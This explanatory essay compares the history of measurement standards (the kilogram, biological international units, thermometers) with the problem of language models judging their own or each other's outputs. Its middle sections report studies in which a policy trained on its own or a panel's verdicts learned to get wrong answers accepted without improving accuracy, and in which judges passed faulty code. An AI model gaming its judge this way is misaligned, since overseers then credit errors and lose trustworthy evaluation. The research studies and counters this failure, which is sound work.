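The six most-used cylinders should wear faster than the three that staff use once a year, and those should wear faster than the three that stay in storage. A balance can then measure the wear as a difference in mass between the groups. Stock and Davidson put the uncertainty from any remaining instability at 5 µg for 2019 to 2025.

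Like BIPM's earlier wear model, the scheme would not detect a change common to all the cylinders, unless washing reversed it. But BIPM now has a check that it lacked before 2014. If the working standards drifted, laboratories with quite different equipment would all appear to shift in the same direction. Between the 2019 and 2024 comparisons, the reference value moved by 8 µg, with an uncertainty of about 10 µg. There is therefore no sign of a large drift, although a drift of 10 µg could easily go unnoticed.

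The metal cylinders are more precise than the experiments, but their masses could all change together. The experiments do not depend on the cylinders' condition. Atomic timekeeping combines two kinds of clock for similar reasons.

The laboratories' combined result fell by about 31 µg between the 2016 trial and the 2019 comparison. CCM's *Guide to the Consensus Value of the kilogram* (2025) attributes shifts of this kind entirely to the experiments, on the grounds that BIPM tracks changes in its cylinders closely. That is probably right, because in 2019 BIPM brought out the three exceptional-use standards, which it had not used since 2014, and a loss of 30 µg in the others should have been obvious. But this assumes that the stored cylinders had kept their mass.

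### What agreement can establish

When a Kibble balance and a silicon sphere give the same mass, neither is likely to have a large error unless their errors happen to match. A shared error would have to come from something both methods use, and they have little in common beyond standards of length and time, which are far more accurate than either experiment. Their agreement is therefore much stronger evidence than agreement between two spheres with the same silicon spacing. But the latest measured difference between the methods has an uncertainty of about 14 µg, so a 10 µg error in one of them would not be noticeable.

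Laboratories can also come to agree partly because of how they look for mistakes. They know the earlier reference values, and a group whose result is far from the others has more reason to search its equipment for faults than one whose result is close. A fault that brings a laboratory's result closer to the average might therefore go undetected much longer. PTB identified a specific fault, which makes its correction credible.

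The laboratories also have a definition to work towards. Because it fixes h, a better experiment could show that the consensus value is wrong, even if every current participant agreed with it. Essay quality has no equivalent definition. For computer code, running tests and having a model read the code are different methods of checking the same thing. Two language models trained on much the same text are probably more like two measurements made with silicon spheres, which share a method.

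CCM has set conditions for letting laboratories issue their own kilograms. At least five experiments must agree with the reference value, have uncertainties of no more than 40 µg per kilogram and give consistent results in two successive comparisons. Three of them must have uncertainties of no more than 20 µg, and the group must include two independent methods. The latest reference value must also lie within 5 µg of the three-comparison average.

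The last condition is now met, since −10.7 µg and −14.9 µg differ by 4.2 µg. The requirement for three highly precise experiments is harder to meet. Only NRC, NIST and PTB had uncertainties below 20 µg in the latest comparison, and NRC's result was 0.4 µg outside its allowed deviation, so only two qualify under a strict reading.

In 2022 the task group discussed ways to handle the disagreement between NRC and PTB. One option was to raise any stated uncertainty below 20 µg to that value, which would have made the results compatible without explaining why they differed. The group found none of the options satisfactory and preferred to wait for better experiments. The gap between the two laboratories' results has since fallen from 50 to 28 µg, and CCM plans the next comparison for 2027.

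## A hidden answer key used to audit a model that judges itself

In July 2026 Chenyu Zhou published a study of a model that trains on its own grades, and checked its answers against a key that the model never saw. Training raised the share of its own answers that the model accepted from 72 to 94 per cent, while the share that were correct stayed near 20 per cent. Zhou then tested which kinds of judge would have caught the wrong answers. Panels of different language models, which have much in common as judges, mostly failed, but a judge that had to write its own answer before grading caught nearly all of them.

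### How the audit works

The questions come from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with a single number as the answer. The main policy was Qwen3-4B, which also served as the judge. Each run goes through this loop twice:

1. The policy writes four answers to each of 128 training questions.
2. The judge scores each answer from 0 to 1. It sees the question, the final answer and the working, but no answer key. A score of 0.5 or more counts as acceptance.
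3. Software pairs an accepted answer with a rejected one to the same question, and direct preference optimisation makes the accepted one more probable.

Outside the loop, software checks the policy's answers to 1,319 separate test questions against the key. The model never sees the key, and the key has no effect on training, so this check measures the drift but does not limit it.

Zhou also turned off the policy's reasoning mode and told it to return only a final answer and a trace of its working in a fixed format. As a result, accuracy was only 20 per cent on problems that the same model solves 93 per cent of the time when it works them out properly. These restrictions gave Zhou many wrong answers to study. They also meant that the judge, once allowed to solve the problems, was far better at them than the policy. A developer who trains a model without such restrictions would not have that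 advantage.

The headline figures are averages over three runs with different random seeds. The wrong answers the judge accepted after training were shorter on average than those it accepted before, so a penalty on long answers would not have caught them. They were well structured but contained arithmetic mistakes.

In a control, Zhou rewarded answers that matched the answer key and left everything else unchanged. Accuracy rose by 3 points, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy changed by less than 1 point. When the judge's verdicts were the reward instead, acceptance rose by 14 points and accuracy did not improve. The inflation therefore came from the self-judging, not from preference training itself. But the policy learned very little in these short runs even from the answer key, so the flat accuracy is weak evidence about how much a model could learn from its own verdicts.

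### The gap between acceptance and truth

The *judge-truth gap* is the share of answers the judge accepts minus the share that are correct. Let a be the policy's accuracy, f the judge's false-positive rate (the share of wrong answers it accepts) and m its false-negative rate (the share of correct answers it rejects). The judge accepts a(1 − m) of all answers correctly and (1 − a)f wrongly. Subtracting a from the total gives

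gap = (1 − a)f − a m.

Since f cannot exceed 1 and m cannot be negative, the gap is at most 1 − a, which it reaches when the judge accepts everything.

Zhou's trained model had an accuracy of 0.20, so the ceiling on its gap was 0.80, and the actual gap was 0.74. The judge accepted 0.94 of all answers, but only 0.20 were correct, so at least 0.74 were both wrong and accepted. The judge therefore accepted at least 92 per cent of the wrong answers. The same calculation gives at least 65 per cent before training, so the judge was poor from the start and training made it worse.

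Zhou ran the experiment on four sizes of Qwen3. The figures below are averages over three seeds on a subset of 128 test questions, which was slightly easier than the full set.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Accepted after | Gap | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 18.0% | 15.9% | 79.4% | 63.5 | 84.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 30.5% | 29.9% | 90.9% | 60.9 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 32.0% | 33.1% | 95.1% | 62.0 | 66.9 |
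| Qwen3-14B | 42.2% | 39.1% | 92.2% | 53.1 | 60.9 |

The three larger models came closer to their ceilings than the smallest model did. Qwen3-14B had the smallest gap, mainly because it was right more often and so had less room for a gap.

The ceiling also explains why a developer using easy questions might not notice the judge's weakness until moving on to harder ones. A policy with 93 per cent accuracy can't have a gap of more than 7 points, even if its judge accepts every wrong answer.

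A gap of zero doesn't prove that the judge is good either. If half the answers are correct and the judge errs on 30 per cent of both the correct and the incorrect ones, the false acceptances and false rejections cancel out. The false-positive rate is more useful, but computing it requires knowing which answers are wrong.

### Why more graders do not close it

Zhou tested whether other models would catch the Qwen policy's errors by having judges from other families grade its wrong answers, without any further training. As the policy trained, the share of wrong answers accepted rose from 48 to 57 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B and from 76 to 92 per cent for Gemma-3-12B. Qwen3-14B accepted 77 per cent of the trained policy's errors. Although the policy had trained only against its own verdicts, its errors had become more convincing to models that played no part in the training.

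Requiring Qwen, Llama and Gemma to agree did not help much. In the most conservative seed, all three still passed 55 per cent of the wrong answers, and the mean over three seeds was 65 per cent. The 55 per cent amounts to 581 answers, compared with about 497 if the judges' errors had been independent. Correlated errors therefore added to the failure, but most of it came from how lenient all three judges had become. Of the 255 answers that all three passed only after training, 117 had not been passed by any of them before.

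Zhou's explanation is that a judge who reads a finished answer responds to how plausible it looks. Let s stand for plausibility, and let judge i accept a wrong answer with probability qᵢ(s), which rises with s. Even if the judges decide separately, they all accept with probability

q₁(s) × q₂(s) × q₃(s),

and this approaches 1 as the policy pushes s high enough for every judge. A majority vote or a weighted average does no better. The proof covers every rule that accepts an answer when all the judges accept it, and that never switches to rejection because one more judge said yes.

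Agreement among judges can be misleading when they tend to accept the same wrong answers. If half of a policy's wrong answers look convincing, and each of three judges accepts 90 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the others, then each judge accepts half of all wrong answers. With independent errors, all three would accept 0.5³, or 12.5 per cent, of the wrong answers. Here they accept (0.9³ + 0.1³)/2, or 36.5 per cent. If training then eliminates the unconvincing half, all three accept 73 per cent of the wrong answers that remain.

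When Zhou made unanimous acceptance the training reward, the policy learned to satisfy all three judges. The share of wrong answers they passed rose from 41 to 73 per cent, averaged over three seeds, and accuracy did not change. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which had no role in the reward, rose from 56 to 85 per cent. The argument depends on the judges having only plausibility to go on, because a judge that runs a program or checks a source can reject an answer however plausible it looks.

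### Shared errors in other panels

Other researchers have measured how often models err together when no policy is training against them. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

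Statisticians summarise this kind of overlap as an effective number of judges. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, then averaging their verdicts reduces random variation only as much as

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges would. However large k becomes, n_eff cannot exceed 1/ρ. For Kohli's panel ρ was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2, and an unlimited supply of similar ones would be worth 2.6.

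Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, calculated the same quantity for several panels, using 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench.

| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 68% | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0% |
| Five open models, two instructions each (Hossain and colleagues) | 63% | 0.18 | 3.8 | 60.3% |
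| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier and five open models (Hossain and colleagues) | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three frontier models come from different companies, yet they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adding weaker models gave the panel more independent evidence but made its majority vote slightly less accurate, so a developer should not choose a panel by its effective number alone. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had already found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and that judges give higher scores to models that resemble them, even after controlling for accuracy.

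Some of the overlap in Kohli's data may reflect ambiguous questions, because the 100 people disagreed strongly on a third of the items. Ambiguity is unlikely to explain all of it, since the panel had a similar effective number, 2.0, on RewardBench. Kohli also tried more sophisticated ways of combining the votes, including weighting them by each judge's known accuracy, but these recovered at most 11 per cent of the accuracy lost through shared errors. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, far from the near-certainty that nine independent votes would justify.

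Using copies of one model is worse still. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports an error correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 within juries of identical Qwen3 models. At a correlation of 0.95, nine copies provide only as much information as 1.05 independent judges.

A judge from another family has some advantage over self-judging. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared 37 models as solvers and checkers and found that checking across families improved results most and self-checking least. Better solvers were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family. Zhou's results suggest that training can erode this advantage, since even a policy trained against a Llama judge ended with a gap of 0.40, averaged over three seeds.

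The information available to the judges seems to matter more than which models are used. *JuryProbe* (Tianxin Zhou and Lin, 2026) altered numbers or names in true statements and showed the altered statements to small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. All three models accepted the same false statement 3 times as often as independent errors would predict when numbers were altered, and 18 times as often when names were altered. When the judges also had a trusted reference text, they never unanimously accepted a false statement.

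### Committing to an answer first

A model that judges itself has no trusted text to compare against, but it can sometimes write its own reference. Under Zhou's remedy, the judge can see the policy's answer but must write its own before comparing the two. Whatever the judge thinks of the policy's answer, it passes only if the two answers match.

When the Qwen3-4B judge had to commit to its own answer before grading, it accepted 1.2 per cent of wrong answers on 128 test questions. When Zhou instead told it to recompute the solution and reject if uncertain, without making it commit, it accepted 71.9 per cent. Hiding the policy's answer worked about as well as committing first. On the full test set, the judge then accepted about 1 per cent of wrong answers and 97 per cent of correct ones. A Llama-3.1-8B judge could barely tell right answers from wrong ones when grading them, but it accepted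 only 3.5 per cent of the wrong ones after committing first.

The comparison changes two things at once, because the judge answers first and can no longer issue a verdict. Zhou attributes the improvement to answering first, but if the judge answered first and could still issue any verdict, its reasoning might still lead it to accept a different answer.

There is a simple reason why the method works. For a wrong answer to pass, the judge must have written the same wrong answer. So if b is the judge's accuracy on the questions the policy got wrong,

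false-positive rate ≤ 1 − b.

If the judge's answer doesn't depend on the policy's, a developer can estimate b by having the judge solve such questions alone. Qwen3-4B solved 93 per cent of the problems, so it should accept wrong answers at most about 7 per cent of the time. The measured rate was lower because two wrong calculations seldom produce the same number. With this limit, the gap is at most (1 − a)(1 − b), or 0.056 at Zhou's figures, compared with 0.80 for an ordinary judge.

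The bound can also test whether a judge is independent of the answer it is shown. The judge that Zhou told to recompute the answer accepted 71.9 per cent of wrong answers, 65 points above the bound, so the displayed answer must have influenced it. Zhou calculates from this excess, Δ, that the judge took at least 2Δ², or 0.84 nats (1.2 bits), of information from the displayed answer. The figure assumes that the judge could solve as many problems when told to recompute as it does alone.

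Zhou then used the committed answer as the training reward. Across three seeds, the judge accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers, which puts the true acceptance rate for wrong answers below about 1 per cent. With the ordinary judge as the reward, that rate rose from 65 to 89 per cent on the same questions. The policy's accuracy stayed about the same with either reward, so committing first removed the false credit without improving the policy's arithmetic.

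### When the judge makes the same mistake

The bound is of little use if the judge can't solve the problem. Zhou tested this on 120 recent programming problems, without any training. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each problem, software picked the one the judge rated highest, and hidden tests checked whether it worked. When Qwen3-1.7B was also the judge, picking from 16 programs instead of taking one at random widened the gap from 0.20 to 0.59, but raised the share of chosen programs that passed the tests only from 27 to 29 per cent.

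Making the small judge commit to a solution first increased the gap slightly, to 0.64, because most of its own solutions were wrong. For Qwen3-8B, committing first reduced the gap from 0.38 to 0.23. Qwen3-14B did no better.

Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, ran a similar test with stronger models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote short programs, Claude Opus 4.8 judged them, and software used the best-scoring ones as the starting point for the next batch. On a task that involved merging overlapping intervals, the judge gave high scores to faulty programs in 90 of 96 cases in one run and 93 of 96 in the other. It quoted the faulty line as a reason for full marks. When the judge committed to its own solution first, the number fell to 0 in both runs.

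In a second task, reading durations such as hours and minutes from text, the judge's own solution was wrong. Having the judge commit to its solution first increased the number of highly scored faulty programs from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. In one run, the final programs passed two-thirds of the hidden checks, the same share as the judge's solution, while the evaluator's score was 0.99.

As an easy precaution, Gozel recommends having the judge solve the tasks beforehand and running its solutions through tests it hasn't seen. Opus solved the interval task in only one of three such attempts, so its success there may have been partly luck. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved it in all three, and even without the remedy it mistook faulty programs for correct ones only 4 times out of 96. The study covers only four small tasks, and Gozel is founding a company that assesses evaluators, but the programs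 and hidden tests are public. Gozel also examined 24 default judge settings in popular evaluation software and found that none makes the judge commit to an answer first, while nine use the recompute instruction that failed in Zhou's test.

*No Free Labels* (2025) supports the same conclusion by comparing a judge's grades with those of human graders. Letting the judge consult its own answer improved its grading only on questions it could already answer, whereas reference answers written by people improved it overall.

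Running a model's code to produce an answer key does not correct the model's misreading of the question. In *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026) trained a small Qwen model to read "at most n" as "fewer than n". The model then wrote its own tasks, and software ran its programs to produce the answer key. At the start of one run, the key contained the misreading in all 431 tasks that the researchers could check. After three rounds of training on such keys, the model gave the correct reading at most 3 per cent of the time. Training on keys from a copy of the model without the misreading raised this to between 23 and 58 per cent.

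A judge that sometimes errs is still useful if its errors differ from the policy's. How often they differ depends heavily on the type of question. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing. On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports 87 per cent agreement among the failing models. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent on those questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent.

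Competition mathematics is much more favourable because there are so many possible wrong answers. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had models from four families solve each problem separately, then used their most common answer to choose among 12 candidate solutions. On 30 problems from the 2024 AIME competition, this method picked a correct solution 56.7 per cent of the time, the best possible result with those candidates. A model scoring its own candidates picked a correct one 30.0 per cent of the time. The whole panel never agreed on a wrong answer to an AIME problem, but it did so on 3 per cent of a set of graduate science questions and 14 per cent of a broad multiple-choice test.

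Panels can work well when their members solve the problem instead of grading a solution, as long as they tend to make different mistakes. Zhou's arithmetic questions are an easy case for having the judge commit to its own answer, because the judge could solve nearly all of them and two wrong answers rarely match. If the policy and judge were equally able and shared a misconception, grading against the judge's committed answer would reward the error, much as a wrong majority vote does.

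### Other models and open-ended tasks

Zhou repeated the training with Gemma-3-12B, a Google model, as both policy and judge. In each of five seeds, the acceptance rate on 256 test questions started at about 65 per cent. It rose to between 81 and 86 per cent in three seeds and ended at 60 and 64 per cent in the other two. Accuracy barely changed in any of them. A developer who ran this training only once would have had a two-in-five chance of seeing nothing wrong.

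Answers grew longer in the three inflated runs, and the share that hit the length limit rose from 14 per cent to between 40 and 44 per cent. But the accepted errors in the Qwen runs had become shorter, so answer length isn't a dependable warning sign.

When Qwen3-4B graded answers from two of the inflated Gemma runs, it accepted 62 and 64 per cent of the wrong ones, but at most 1 per cent when it had to solve the problems first. Part of this difference may arise because Zhou gave the solver 2,048 tokens with reasoning turned on and the grader only 256. Training Gemma on the solver's verdicts prevented the inflation in all three seeds Zhou tried.

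Zhou also found the judging weakness on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, but the core training experiments all used school arithmetic. TruthfulQA would be a demanding test of having the judge commit to its own answer first, since a judge that holds the misconception would write it down as its answer.

The method also needs a final answer that software can match. Many different summaries of a news article are acceptable, and a good one may differ from the judge's in almost every sentence. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) found that showing a judge the original article made its complaints about a summary more precise, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82 per cent of that improvement. They also found that a reference helped on questions with one right answer.

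For open-ended work, Zhou suggests that a judge could commit to a grading rubric or a set of runnable tests before it sees the answer, but leaves this for later research. The bound in its current form would not apply to a rubric, because a wrong answer could satisfy a sensible rubric without matching anything the judge had written.

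## Biological units and early thermometers: standards without an outside definition

Scientists have sometimes had to measure things without an outside definition. Biologists have measured the strength of medicines for over a century by comparing them with stored batches of material, and the people who built the first thermometers had no independent way to check a temperature. These cases may be more relevant than the kilogram's history to training a model to write fair summaries or give good legal advice, because nobody has found an equivalent for those tasks of the answer keys used in arithmetic or the Planck constant that now defines the kilogram.

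### A unit in a vial

In the 1890s doctors began treating diphtheria with serum from horses exposed to the bacterium, but the serum's strength varied from batch to batch. *International Biological Reference Preparations for Epidemic Infectious Diseases* (Rampling, Page and Horby, 2019) reports that production succeeded in France but an English product failed, apparently because the serum was too weak. The German scientist Paul Ehrlich proposed keeping one batch as a standard and measuring the strength of all others against it. *Applying the science of measurement to biology* traces the first International Unit (IU) to this idea. The League of Nations began supplying international standards in the 1920s, and the World Health Organization (WHO) later took over the work.

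An international unit (IU) is an amount of biological activity defined only by a particular stored preparation, often freeze-dried and sealed in glass. Weighing the active ingredient often can't replace this standard, because two batches with the same mass of a hormone can differ in their effect. According to NIBSC, the British institute that supplies more than 95 per cent of WHO's standards, the first standard for a substance gets an arbitrary number of units. BIPM cites infliximab, an arthritis drug, whose standard was given a value of 500 IU per vial after 26 participants in 15 countries had tested it. If the number had been 50, every measurement of infliximab in IU would be a tenth as large, but all comparisons between batches would be the same.

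Vials of an international standard are scarce, so laboratories calibrate their own working standards against them. Mee, Bentley and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of a pseudotyped virus neutralization assay*, made one for antibodies to Lassa virus from the blood plasma of people who had recovered. They dilute a sample until it blocks only half of the infections in a dish of cells, do the same with the working standard, and calculate

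sample's strength = (sample's dilution / working standard's dilution) × working standard's assigned value.

If a working standard of 40 IU per millilitre reaches the halfway point at a 100-fold dilution and a sample reaches it at 200-fold, the sample has 80 IU per millilitre. Anything that makes the cells easier to infect on a given day affects both dilutions, so its effect largely cancels. The results are still very rough by a metrologist's standards. Mee and colleagues' measurements varied by about 28 per cent from run to run, whereas BIPM's kilogram error in 2014 was 0.0000035 per cent.

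### Passing the unit on

Stocks of a standard eventually run out. Laboratories in several countries then test a candidate replacement against the old standard, and WHO's expert committee gives it a value based on the laboratories' consensus. If the old vial holds 100 IU and the new one is 1.2 times as active, the new one gets 120 IU. WHO's *Recommendations for the preparation, characterization, establishment and use* (2026) sets out the current procedure and replaces guidance from 2004.

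A replacement standard is meant to keep the international unit (IU) the same size. NIBSC nevertheless states that the new unit is formally traceable only to the contents of the new vial, not to the first standard, and that the replacement's value therefore has no uncertainty. The international prototype of the kilogram was also right by definition, but it was a single object for 130 years. Each replacement defines the IU by a new object, so any error in comparing the new standard with the old one becomes part of the unit.

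Suppose that replacement k changes the size of the unit by a fraction e_k. After n replacements the unit has changed by a factor of

(1 + e₁)(1 + e₂) … (1 + e_n).

If the errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 3 per cent, they partly cancel, and the typical total after n replacements is about 3√n per cent. A steady bias compounds. If each standard loses 2 per cent of its activity in storage, unnoticed, before the laboratories compare it with its successor, they will credit the successor with about 2 per cent too many units. The unit therefore shrinks by 2 per cent with each replacement, and after n replacements it is 0.98ⁿ of its original size.

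| Replacements | Typical total from independent 3% errors | Total from an unnoticed 2% loss each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 4.2% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 5.2% | 5.9% |
| 5 | 6.7% | 9.6% |
| 10 | 9.5% | 18.3% |

Adding more laboratories reduces only the random error, because they all use vials from the same ageing stock. Scientists can detect a loss of activity by storing some vials at a warmer temperature. If those lose activity faster, scientists can estimate how quickly the cold ones are ageing, much as BIPM inferred wear from the number of weighings.

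Setting the standard's uncertainty to zero hides the error that builds up as standards are replaced. A laboratory that measures a drug to 4 per cent against the sixth standard can correctly report 4 per cent when it compares that drug with others measured the same way. If it compares the drug with one from a clinical trial that used the first standard, the random errors of five replacements contribute 6.7 per cent, and the total uncertainty rises to √(4² + 6.7²), or 7.8 per cent, before any allowance for bias.

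When each judge supplies the training labels for its successor, the judges form a similar chain with many more links. If errors built up in the same way over 400 updates, independent errors of 0.1 per cent per update would add up to about 2 per cent, while a steady upward bias of the same size would add up to about 49 per cent.

### Two units for heparin

For decades, heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, was measured in two units, the International Unit (IU) and one maintained by the United States Pharmacopeia (USP), which sets quality standards for medicines. American manufacturers used the USP unit. USP's official specification, *Heparin Sodium Injection*, warned that this unit was independent of the IU and not equivalent to it. *The US regulatory and pharmacopeia response to the global heparin contamination crisis* (Szajek, Chess and colleagues, 2016) reports that the two units drifted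 10 per cent apart over 30 years and attributes this to better reference materials and changes in the tests.

WHO replaced its standard at least twice in that time. *A Collaborative Study Designed to Establish the 4th International Standard for Heparin* (Thomas, Curtis and Barrowcliffe, 1984) describes a comparison among 22 laboratories, and 24 laboratories later calibrated the fifth standard against the fourth. In the later comparison, USP's clotting test generally gave the new material a slightly lower value than the other methods did. This difference could explain part of the gap, because it would make the new IU slightly smaller than the old one on USP's test.

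In 2009 USP adopted a new test and calibrated a new reference standard directly against WHO's fifth, which removed the difference, so a vial with the same label now contained less drug. FDA (2010), the US medicines regulator, announced that tests in animals and human plasma had found about 10 per cent less anticoagulant activity in the new heparin. USP expected no clinical effect, partly because doctors monitor patients and adjust the dose. FDA broadly agreed but advised closer monitoring in cases such as heart surgery, and suggested that hospitals keep old and new stocks apart.

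Comparing the two units cannot show which of them changed, for the same reason that weighing two cylinders against each other cannot. The change mattered, even though both units were arbitrary at first, because American doctors had learned their doses in USP units. Once people have attached knowledge to a unit, its size is no longer arbitrary. Likewise, a judge's score of 0.8 means nothing in particular until a developer finds that answers scoring above it are safe to release. If the scale then drifts, that finding no longer holds.

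### References that behave like real samples

Calibrating two methods to a shared reference can make them disagree. Suppose two laboratory methods both read 100 for a patient's blood sample. A freeze-dried reference reads 100 on the first method but 80 on the second, because processing has altered a part of the molecule that only the second detects. If laboratories then adjust both methods so that the reference reads 100, they will multiply all the second method's results by 1.25, and the patient's sample will read 125 on that method.

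A reference is *commutable* if readings from different methods relate to each other in the same way for the reference as for real samples. Testing this requires running the reference and a range of real samples through each method.

Researchers met this problem in the 1980s with low-molecular-weight heparin, which has shorter chains than ordinary heparin. Twenty-five laboratories in 13 countries measured three preparations using nine methods. The results varied widely between laboratories and methods when they used the standard for ordinary heparin, but the laboratories agreed much more closely when they used one of the three preparations as the standard for the other two.

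A replacement can also come from a different source than its predecessor. *Performance and comparability of laboratory methods for measuring ferritin concentrations* (Garcia-Casal, Peña-Rosas and colleagues, 2018) lists three successive reference materials for ferritin, a protein that stores iron. The first came from liver, the second from spleen, and the third, a recombinant form, from genetically modified cells. The review found that common methods performed comparably, but it notes that WHO had no specific recommendation on commutability.

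Even a good standard does not guarantee that laboratories will agree. Avumegah, Mattiuzzo and colleagues (2023), in *Availability and use of Standards in vaccine development*, explain that laboratories testing COVID-19 vaccines also had to share procedures and key ingredients to get comparable results. According to slides from IABS, an alliance for biological standardisation, WHO's draft guidance required separate units or calibrations for tests that measure different things, such as the amount of a vaccine ingredient and the protection it gives.

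Developers face the same difficulty when they use stored answers to put two judges on a common scale. The judges may respond alike to clumsy answers from an old model but differently to polished ones from a new model. Adjusting their scores based on the old answers could then make them less comparable on the new ones.

### Testing a thermometer before anyone can measure temperature

The philosopher Hasok Chang describes a harder version of the problem in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). A thermometer shows the height of a liquid or the pressure of a gas, and its user infers the temperature T from that reading y by some rule, T = f(y). To test the rule, the user must know the true temperature, which requires a thermometer already shown to be accurate.

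Eighteenth-century thermometer makers usually marked the freezing and boiling points of water on the glass and divided the distance between them evenly. This assumes that the liquid expands evenly with temperature, which can't be true of every liquid because their readings disagree. When a mercury thermometer reads 50, an alcohol thermometer reads about 44 and a water thermometer about 26.

Jean-André De Luc of Geneva tried to find out which thermometer liquid was most accurate by mixing equal weights of water at 0 and 100 degrees. Mercury thermometers came closest to reading 50 in the mixture. But the mixture is at 50 only if warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at every temperature, and nobody could check that without a reliable thermometer.

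In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault tested thermometers by checking whether those of the same type agreed with each other. He needed no theory of heat or known temperature, only the assumption that an object has one temperature at a time. If two thermometers in the same bath give different readings, at least one of them is wrong. Makers set every instrument to agree at 0 and 100, so the test is whether they also agree at other temperatures.

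Mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass disagreed by several degrees at high temperatures, because each kind of glass expands differently. Air thermometers agreed to within a few tenths of a degree, even when Regnault filled them with air at different densities. He chose air as his standard without claiming to have proved that it expands evenly.

Regnault's test can disqualify a type of instrument but cannot prove that one is right, because it cannot detect an error that every instrument shares. Passing is stronger evidence if the experimenter has varied many things that should make no difference. Regnault's mercury thermometers might have passed if they had all been made of identical glass.

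Developers can test a judge's consistency without human labels, for instance by swapping the order of two answers. A judge that prefers answer A in one order and answer B in the other must be wrong at least once. But a judge that always prefers the longer answer would pass this test.

### Correcting the standard one started from

People first judged heat by touch. Early instruments called thermoscopes showed whether something was warmer or cooler but had no numbers, and people trusted them because they mostly agreed with touch. Later, people trusted thermoscopes over touch. If someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, but a thermoscope gives a single reading.

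Chang calls this kind of progress *epistemic iteration*. Scientists use a standard they know to be imperfect to build a better one, then use the better one to correct the first. Chang argues that they can trust the new instrument partly because it agrees with touch in clear cases, such as ice and boiling water, where touch is reliable. They would have had no reason to trust an instrument that contradicted touch everywhere. The instrument is also more consistent and reveals smaller differences, advantages that do not come from touch, so scientists have a reason to prefer it where the two conflict.

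Scientists corrected the boiling point in a similar way. They marked their thermometers using boiling water, then found with those thermometers that the water's temperature varied with the vessel and the manner of boiling. In 1777 a Royal Society committee led by Henry Cavendish recommended using the steam above the water instead, because the steam's temperature is steadier.

An imperfect instrument can be accurate enough to measure its own error. In the mid-nineteenth century William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined temperature through the theory of heat engines, without reference to any particular substance. Thomson and James Joule then used the slight change in a gas's temperature as it passes through a porous plug to work out how far gas thermometers depart from this scale. They had to measure that change with ordinary thermometers, but the resulting error was small because it affected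 only the correction. If a reading needs a correction of 0.5 degrees, and the measured correction is off by 2 per cent, the corrected reading is off by 0.01 degrees.

A simple model shows when repeated correction helps. If each round passes on a fraction k of the previous error e_n and adds a fresh error d, then

e_(n+1) = k e_n + d.

Starting from no error, with k = 0.5 and d = 2 per cent, the error never exceeds 4 per cent. With k = 1, as when laboratories calibrate each vial against the last, it grows by 2 points every time. If k is greater than 1, the error grows faster at each step, which resembles what happened to self-rewarding models whose initial scores were poor. Thomson and Joule could get k well below 1 because they had a theory of heat and measurements of energy, which gave them information that comparing a standard with its successor does not provide.

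The model assumes a true value to approach. Chang is more cautious, and distinguishes epistemic iteration from mathematical iteration because scientists do not have the right answer defined in advance. They judge progress by qualities such as precision, consistency and the range of cases a standard covers.

By this argument, a developer could be right to trust a trained judge over the human ratings it learned from. But disagreement with the raters is not in itself evidence that the judge has improved, because drift would also cause disagreement. People could explain why touch was an unreliable standard for temperature. A hand adapts to the water it has been in, so the same water can feel warm to one hand and cool to the other. A developer would have a comparable reason to trust the judge if the raters had missed a calculation error that anyone can recheck. The judge's agreement with its own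 earlier verdicts would not be enough to justify that trust.

### Standards that agree on the wrong thing

The main objection to relying on coherence is that standards can become more consistent without measuring what people care about. They can also be consistent in several incompatible ways. In *Update on Non-Interchangeability of Botulinum Neurotoxin Products*, Brin, Nelson and colleagues (2024) explain that each maker of botulinum toxin uses its own reference standard and its own test, so doctors cannot convert one product's units into another's. A vial of Botox holds 100 units, one of Dysport 500 and one of Myobloc 5,000. Brin works for AbbVie, which makes Botox and may benefit if doctors do not switch. But the FDA has also required the products' labels to warn since 2000 that the units cannot be converted.

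In a more serious case, contaminated heparin caused several deaths in the United States and hundreds of adverse reactions worldwide in 2007 and 2008. Szajek and colleagues report that the contaminant, a chemically modified form of chondroitin sulfate, could pass USP's clotting test for potency. The test measured how much a sample slowed clotting, and the contaminant also slowed clotting, though by a different mechanism than heparin. Someone had apparently added it deliberately, for profit.

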